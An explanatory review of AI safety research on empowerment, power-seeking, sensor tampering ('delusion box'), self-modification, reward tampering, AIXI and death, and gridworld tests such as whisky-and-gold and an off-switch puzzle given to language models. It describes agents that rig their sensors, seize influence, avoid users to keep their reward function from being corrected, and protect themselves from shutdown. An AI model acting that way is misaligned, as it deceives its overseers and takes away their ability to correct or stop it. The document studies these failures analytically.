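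The flying agent simplified its world, while the climbing agent added structures to its own. These changes made each world easier to move through for an agent with the builder's abilities, but a different kind of agent placed there generally had less empowerment than the builder did. An empowerment-maximising robot could therefore improve a building for itself in ways that made it worse for people.

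In another world, a stream of lava separated the agent from a larger area. Touching the lava would kill the agent and leave it with zero empowerment. The agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed. Nobody had programmed it to build bridges or given it a separate penalty for dying.

In a third world, the lava spread from one corner. The agent usually made a small island to stand on. Sometimes it dug an underground cave and sealed the entrance, or stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. It survived all of about 50 trials. Even when it retreated to a cave instead of stopping the lava, it kept digging tunnels because they gave it more places to go.

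These results depend on the score counting only the agent's location. If the score had counted the position of every block, moving blocks would have been valuable in itself. If the agent had been able to add a record of its actions to the score, it could have increased its empowerment without building anything. The agent also had an exact model of the world and chose its actions by searching, so the experiments are weak evidence of what a trained agent would learn to build.

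### From control to power

An agent that maximises reward may seek power to secure that reward, as Cohen's agent does when it protects its camera. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that power-seeking can also follow directly from maximising empowerment. If two regions offer the same short-term reward but one allows more actions, a reward-maximising agent might be indifferent between them, while an empowerment-maximising agent would prefer the one that allows more actions.

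The example is convincing, but their mathematical result about AIXI is weaker. They calculate an estimate of empowerment, which in simplified form is

$$\hat{\mathfrak{E}} = \mathfrak{E} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*\,\|\,\zeta\big)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, and $\zeta$ is Self-AIXI's prediction of its own actions. As Self-AIXI learns, the second term falls to zero, and the estimate rises to the true empowerment. This can happen without any change in the true empowerment, so the result doesn't show that the agent moves towards states where it has more control. The paper has no experiments that test this.

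An agent scored on its own sensors might also have less reason to seek power after rigging them. Once the sensors held a complete record of its actions, controlling more of the grid would not raise its score. It would still have a reason to protect itself and the record, and it could gain from having more actions to choose from. Going from five actions to ten would raise the five-step maximum from 11.61 to 16.61 bits.

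If designers prevent the agent from rigging its sensors by scoring it on its influence over real things, it can increase its score only by gaining real influence. This change therefore strengthens its incentive to seek power over the world.

### Controlling observations and responding to them

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent's empowerment, or control over its observations, with its plasticity, or the influence of its observations on its later actions. It measures empowerment as the information flowing from actions to observations, and plasticity as the information flowing the other way. Empowerment here is the control a particular agent has as it actually behaves, not the most that any choice of actions could achieve.

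They prove that the two quantities share a limit over any given period:

$$\text{empowerment} + \text{plasticity} \le m$$

The limit $m$ depends on the length of the period and the number of possible actions and observations. With two of each, it is about 1 bit per step. An agent that chooses bits at random and sees each one repeated back uses the whole limit for empowerment, while one that watches random bits and copies each in its next action uses it all for plasticity.

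Abel and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, a random process controls the light, and the lever does nothing. In the rightmost room, the mouse has full control of the light. A mouse that maximises empowerment goes to the rightmost room, where it can learn nothing about the random process, even if that process is slowly changing.

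In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, an account of a 2026 talk, Hadi reports Abel's explanation that control and responsiveness conflict only near the limit. An agent with little of either can increase both. It can also alternate between periods of control and periods of adaptation.

Plasticity, by this definition, measures how much an agent's observations affect its actions, which is different from how much it learns about the world. An agent could have high plasticity because it reacts to static, and it would have zero plasticity if it learned a great deal but never let that affect its actions. Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead measure how observations affect an agent's memory or beliefs.

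*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) calculates what an agent that maximises plasticity would do. In a world with two states and two actions, the agent ends with about 0.92 bits of plasticity per step and no empowerment. In a larger world, it can enter a room where its actions have predictable effects or one where every action moves it to a random place. It heads for the random room because varied observations let it vary its responses.

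Rewarding both quantities would not necessarily fix this. At the five stations, an agent could alternate between BOX and STATIC, choosing random bits at BOX and repeating the previous coin toss whenever it returned to STATIC. It would average half a bit of empowerment and half a bit of plasticity per step, reaching the limit without learning anything or affecting anything outside the box.

### Maximising somebody else's empowerment

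An assistant could maximise a person's empowerment instead of its own. This is attractive because the assistant would not need to know what the person wanted. It could unlock doors, repair tools and teach skills that would be useful for many goals. Abel and colleagues cite a 2017 proposal by Salge and Polani to use empowerment in place of the three laws of robotics from science fiction.

At Abel's talk, the psychologist Alison Gopnik compared this objective to caring for a child. Caregivers keep children alive, but they also expand what the children will eventually be able to do. She added that children seem to seek gains in empowerment more than a high level of it. Once they have mastered a toy, they move on to another.

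Rewarding an agent for gains in its score would not by itself prevent sensor tampering. As with the needs in Metoyer's puzzles, the intermediate values cancel out, so the gains add up to the final score minus the starting one. The agent would still do best by ending with the highest score available, which might require rigging a sensor.

An assistant could make the same mistake with a person's senses. Suppose a headset shows the person a different picture for every sequence of five commands. With five possible commands at each step, the person has 11.61 bits of control over what they see. A wheelchair that could reach 61 places in five moves would give them 5.93 bits. An assistant scored on the person's control over their observations would choose the headset over the wheelchair, even if the person wanted to go outside.

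Measuring the person's influence over the world would be better, but it could still miss what they value. Suppose someone wants to live in a cottage within easy reach of four places, while a flat in town is within easy reach of sixteen. The cottage scores 2 bits and the flat scores 4, so the assistant would favour the flat. Salge and colleagues recognise the same limitation when an agent maximises its own empowerment, since the algorithm will not seek a desired state if that state offers few options.

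The pendulum experiments tested helping only with simulated agents. The right-hand agent maximised the empowerment of the left-hand one, which continued to maximise its own. With this help, the left-hand pendulum reached the upright position in many cases where it was too weak to do so alone. With a stronger helper, it succeeded in a wider range of cases.

The same method produced a less attractive result in a simulated flock of 100 agents, where 99 maximised the empowerment of one leader. The leader gained more control over its heading and moved in the opposite direction to the rest. The others aligned with each other and gave up their own freedom to choose a direction. The simulation shows that empowering one agent can reduce the freedom of others, although it did not include bystanders with objectives of their own.

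The formula for noisy actions shows how an assistant might harm a bystander. Suppose two people share a workspace, and each has 1 bit of empowerment because the other gets in the way. If the assistant serves only one of them, it can raise that person's empowerment to 2 bits by immobilising the other. Maximising the sum of both people's empowerment would not rule this out, because the total is 2 bits either way. If they interfered with each other more, so that each had only half a bit, immobilising one would raise the total from 1 bit to 2.

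## Would these agents damage or rewrite themselves?

The delusion box lets an agent rewrite what it sees, but nothing can change the program that chooses its actions. Real agents' programs run on computers that can break and that people can reprogram. Orseau told MIRI that the standard model covers part of this danger. An agent can predict that a falling anvil will crush its sensors and motors and so end its rewards. But the model treats the agent's "brain" as unbreakable, so it leaves out any damage that would change how the agent makes decisions.

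### When the world can overwrite the agent

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's program inside the environment. Each action now has a third part, the program the agent proposes to run at the next step. The environment returns the program that will actually run, which may be different. An agent can therefore lose its program by choosing a new one or because something in the environment overwrites it.

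For comparison, they introduce a survival agent, which scores 1 at every step where its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. Statement 5 is that this agent will stop exploring in some environments. Suppose pressing a button deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent is confident enough of this, it never presses the button again. If the button later became harmless, or even useful for survival, the agent would not find out.

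For the reward agent, Ring and Orseau consider a world with only two possible programs: the original and a "simpleton" that takes the same action forever. The original makes the delusion box show a reward of 1, and the simpleton makes it show 0. The agent therefore gets 1 at every step while its original program survives and 0 after the simpleton replaces it, the same scores the survival agent gets. Ring and Orseau conclude in Statement 6 that the optimal reward agent and the optimal survival agent are equivalent.

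This result depends on the box, which lets the agent give itself the maximum reward. Without it, an agent earning 0.6 might risk its program for a chance of earning 0.9. An agent that already gets the maximum can increase its total only by lasting longer, which is also why Cohen's agent would defend its camera against comets. Like Statement 4, the argument covers only an agent that already knows its world, and it assumes that the agent can fake its reward while still seeing everything else.

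### Blindness or safety

The prediction agent has a harder choice, because it can't see danger while it uses the box. In this case, the simpleton sets the box to pass on the world's real observations, so many of the agent's forecasts would fail after the replacement.

Suppose that half of the agent's forecasts come true when it watches the world, and all of them do when it uses the box. If it uses the box immediately, there is a 1% chance at each step that the simpleton replaces it. It could instead spend 20 steps watching for danger while it finds a safe place, and then use the box there. Over 40 steps, it makes an average of 36.6 correct forecasts if it uses the box immediately and 30 if it finds safety first. Over 100 steps, the averages are 81.7 and 90. Finding safety first becomes the better plan at 72 steps. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma" and suspect that the agent would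 find the box appealing anyway.

The goal agent faces a similar conflict, but the outcome depends on its goal. It might hide, remove threats or negotiate until it is safe enough to use the box. It might also reach its goal without the box, unless doing so is more dangerous than using it.

According to Statement 7, the knowledge agent does not reduce to a survival agent. It has to protect its program, because a simpleton would not choose informative actions, but survival alone gives it no utility. Ring and Orseau argue this using a simpler agent that scores a point whenever it sees something it did not predict. This agent must stay intact to score, but it must also keep looking for surprises, because it scores nothing where everything is predictable. In a partly random world, however, it could find surprises by staying safely beside a source of random noise.

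### Three ways to judge a rewrite

An agent that can edit its own program might also do the damage itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study agents that can replace their policy or their utility function at any step. What such an agent does depends on how it judges the future:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
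- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function and assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent uses its current utility function but recognises that the new policy will choose its later actions.

If $u_t$ is the current utility function, $\pi$ the current policy and $\pi_{t+1}$ the policy that the action installs, the values of an action are

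$$\begin{aligned} Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1}(h_t) + \gamma V^{\pi}(h_t)\right] \\ Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h_t) + \gamma V^{\pi}(h_t)\right] \\ Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h_t) + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}(h_t)\right] \end{aligned}$$

where each $V$ judges later steps in the same way as the $Q$ it belongs to.

Their example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can set its own utility to 1 forever. Suppose the agent plays one game per step, wins 60% of them, and values a win at 1. After the change it would have no reason to prefer good moves, and it would win only 10%. If each step counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, the agents value their options as follows:

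| Agent | Keep the utility function | Set utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. Giving itself maximum utility is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. Afterwards it might care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, or it might care about nothing, not even whether people shut it down. An ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting itself, so it may do so by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy makes only changes that leave its later actions equally good by its original utility function. For example, it could rewrite its code to run faster.

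The theorem about realistic agents improves on an earlier result by Hibbard, who showed only that at least one optimal policy doesn't modify itself. Ignorant agents also have such a policy, so Hibbard's result offers little reassurance. But the newer theorem assumes that the agent knows what each edit will do, and an agent that misjudged an edit could still badly damage itself. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports who won.

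Another assumption is that an agent's beliefs about the world do not change when it rewrites itself. Without this assumption, an information-seeking agent might raise its score by erasing its memory. Suppose it learns 10 bits, wipes its memory and learns them again. If its score counts only gains, it gets 20 bits. If its score is the drop in its uncertainty, the wipe subtracts 10 bits and relearning only restores them. Orseau also warned MIRI that an agent would generally find it difficult to notice when something else had altered its memory.

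### Rocks, diamonds and a changeable reward

The reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer, so an agent may be able to edit it or influence the people who update it. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run any code by making particular moves.

To study the problem, they add rewards for rocks to their grid with the diamond. The reward at each step is

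$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each setting $\theta$ is either 1 or −1, and the agent can flip it by standing on a particular tile. The designers want diamonds, but the settings start out reversed and reward rocks. If the agent visits the user, who stands on another tile, the user corrects both settings.

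An optimal agent that maximises observed reward sets both numbers to 1 and gathers everything. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it receives 2 per step, but the intended reward function would give 0.

The proposed remedy is current-reward optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that rewrite themselves. The agent imagines possible futures and scores them all with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by planning to inflate later rewards. If the function changes, the agent switches to the new one and may undo its own work, for example by pushing rocks out of the goal area to make room for diamonds.

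An agent that anticipates a correction to its reward function will protect the function. It foresees that it would stop gathering rocks after the correction, so it avoids the user, leaves the tiles alone and gathers rocks. An indifferent agent plans as if its current reward function will determine all its future actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user or to change the settings itself. In the example, it ends up with the corrected function and gathers diamonds.

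The two claims rest on slightly different assumptions:

| Assumption about the reward function | Protective agent | Indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|
| It affects the world only through the agent's actions | Needed | Needed |
| It scores states of the world, not its own future settings | Needed | Needed |
| Its settings reveal nothing about how the world will change | Needed | Not needed |

Under these assumptions, the only instrumental goal a protective agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it, and an indifferent agent has none. The assumptions can fail in realistic ways. If other people can read the reward function, the agent may edit it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. A protective agent may also edit its reward function to learn something useful from a user's reaction. An indifferent agent avoids this because it plans as if it will never see the later settings.

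An agent that is indifferent to changes in its reward function will let its user correct the function, but it has no reason to prevent accidental corruption either. It may also step on a settings tile that is on its path, because it has no reason to avoid the tile.

### What protection costs when the original was wrong

The intended function subtracts 1 point per step for each rock in the goal area. A protective agent that keeps one rock there for 1,000 steps therefore loses 1,000 points under the intended function but gains 1,000 under its own. The obvious remedy is for the designers to correct the agent's function, but the agent tries to prevent this.

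Everitt and colleagues (2016) identify the same problem in realistic agents and describe two less obvious forms of it. If designers want an agent's utility function to change as it learns what people value, the agent may modify itself to stop learning, which would leave it with its first guess about those values. If designers make the agent explore, it may remove its tendency to explore, because exploring usually lowers the utility it expects.

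An agent that is uncertain about its intended reward function, like the agents Dewey proposed, avoids this conflict. In the grid, it visits the user as soon as possible to find out what to gather. Everitt and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions, the only instrumental goal it can have for the user's feedback is to make that feedback more informative. That goal could still lead the agent to interrogate the user by force. The agent may also ignore a valid correction if its designers gave it a poor model of how users behave.

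Alternatively, the agent could optimise the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed some harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It cannot change that reward function by avoiding the user, but it must correctly predict what would have happened.

### When death is worth zero

AIXI's hypotheses include programs that stop producing observations. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret this as death. If a hypothesis $\nu$ gives each possible observation-and-reward pair $e$ a probability $\nu(e\mid ha)$, the probability of dying after action $a$ is whatever is missing from the total:

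$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e\mid ha)$$

If the probabilities of all the possible observations add up to 0.9, the agent has a 10% chance of dying. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent plans exactly as if death were a state that gave a reward of 0 forever.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't normally affect the choices of an agent that lives forever. Here it can, because death keeps a value of zero while the values of other outcomes change. The earlier example with rewards of −1 and −2 showed one consequence of this. Martin and colleagues prove two general results for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it, provided that some other action is worth more than zero. If rewards are always negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Subtracting 1 from rewards that range from 0 to 1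 therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best.

Ring and Orseau's knowledge agent has a utility of $-\rho(h)$, which is always negative. If its world could end and it assigned the end a utility of zero, it would prefer dying to continuing to learn. The 2016 paper on self-modification uses $1-\rho(h)$ instead, which removes this incentive. The surprise-avoiding Tetris agents ended their games early for a similar reason. Expected information gain and empowerment cannot be negative, so an agent that maximises either one never does better by dying, though it may be indifferent to dying if it expects to get no more of what it maximises.

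Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that preferred death would destroy itself once it was capable enough to find a way, and designers would not have to specify in advance which behaviour should trigger this. They acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to end its existence would be a considerable challenge.

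An agent that is still learning about its world can also misjudge its risk of death, because it never observes its own death. Suppose it thinks that its world is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% risk of death at every step. After surviving 20 steps, it is 89% sure that the world is safe, even if it has just been lucky. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it takes falls to zero, whatever the true risk. AIXI can still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, as long as it never jumps.

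### Why thorough exploration ends badly

An agent is "asymptotically optimal" if, in any computable world, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it finds itself. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that such an agent is certain to end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself. The paper compares incapacitation to a psychiatric hospital taking away patients' pens. The main assumption is that the true world offers no way to get almost perfect reward forever.

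According to the proof, the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has jumped off a roof three times and survived. Some computable world matches everything it has seen so far but gives perfect reward forever after the fourth jump. To be optimal in that world too, the agent has to jump again, and the same argument applies to a fifth jump. If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 jumps and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

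The theorem does not establish how long this takes, so it is weak evidence about an agent that runs for a limited time. It also shows that asymptotic optimality is a weak guarantee, because an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if nothing it could do there would work better.

The theorem does not apply to AIXI because AIXI can stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. Given the agent's starting beliefs, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If an attempt at step 100 fails, the agent is 99% sure that the action will always give 0, and another attempt is worth at most 0.455. The agent therefore stops trying the action, even though it might have started giving 1 at the next step.

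BayesExp and a similar agent called Inq explore by seeking information, and the theorem by Cohen and colleagues applies to both. This can be consistent with the proof by Orseau et al. that an information-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps, because an agent can avoid a trap only if it has some reason to expect one. An untested button may look like a good source of information until the agent presses it. The theorem doesn't directly cover an agent that seeks only information, because its proof relies on the possibility of perfect reward, so neither result settles whether such an agent would eventually destroy itself.

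Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor, as BoMAI does, but plans over a longer horizon. It has a similar guarantee of eventually matching the mentor's reward. In a simple simulation with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. But it is only as safe as the mentor, who could make a fatal mistake.

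### Whisky and gold

The best-known test of whether a learning agent will impair itself comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). An agent earns 50 points by reaching a gold coin, which ends the episode. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points, but drinking makes it act at random 90% of the time, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky.

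Suppose each step loses the agent 1 point, and the gold is 4 steps away past the flask, 6 steps away around it, and 30 steps away for a drunk agent. Going around is worth 44, and drinking is worth 25. Q-learning calculates values as if the best possible actions will follow, so it values drinking at 51, as if the agent would then walk straight to the gold. Sarsa, a similar method, learns from the actions the agent actually takes, so its values reflect the stumbling and the agent learns to avoid the flask.

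Here a Q-learning agent, like the ignorant agent, wrongly assumes that it will keep acting as it does now. Everitt and colleagues suggest that methods like Q-learning may be naturally indifferent to changes in their reward function, while some versions of Sarsa may naturally protect it. If so, this assumption makes an agent easy to correct but also careless about damaging itself.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) uses a smaller grid, 4 squares by 2, to make training easier. Wandering at random does little harm in such a small space, so the researchers made a drunk agent's random moves tend to lead away from the gold.

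Language models now score well on the original puzzle without training on it. In tests for *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, four models averaged between 43.8 and 47.9 points, compared with a maximum the researchers estimated at about 45. The prompt showed the grid and the available actions but did not explain the rewards or dangers. The scores alone do not show whether a model foresaw the whisky's effect, or even whether it avoided the flask.

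A related puzzle in the same study tests whether an agent will resist being switched off. One of the Qwen models appeared to behave safely, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch-off tile for an object to collect. After the tile shut it down, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) removes an obvious clue by describing the whisky only as an "item" worth 5 points, so the agent has to learn from experience that the item affects its behaviour. All these tests involve an agent whose actions become unreliable, but none lets the agent edit its own goals or permanently destroy itself.

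### The five objectives compared

None of these theorems involves empowerment. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that an agent seeking empowerment should avoid death, which would reduce its empowerment to zero, and damage that would narrow its future options. This fits the behavior of the block-building agent, which kept itself out of the lava.

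The argument applies more strongly to damaging the agent's body than to rewriting its program. If an agent in a completely safe place replaced its program with the simpleton, its motors could still do everything they could before, so its empowerment would stay the same. The agent would have a reason to keep a working program only if it might need one to stay safe or gain more control.

The theorems about rewriting apply to reward, goal, prediction and information objectives alike, as long as the agent's utility and beliefs do not depend on the rewriting itself. The table covers the other results:

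| Objective | Proved | Argued | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they always are. Ends up destroyed or incapacitated if it is asymptotically optimal and perfect reward is out of reach. | Acts like a survival agent once it can fake its reward. | Whether trained agents would protect their own programs |
| Goal | No separate result | Finds a safe place before faking its goal, or reaches the goal honestly. | Whether trained agents would do either |
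| Prediction | No separate result | Must choose between seeing danger and making perfect forecasts. | Whether trained agents would blind themselves |
| Information | Avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. | Protects its program, but not for the sake of survival alone. | Whether its exploration would eventually destroy it |
| Empowerment | No separate result | Avoids death and the loss of future options. | Whether it would keep its own program working when it was safe |
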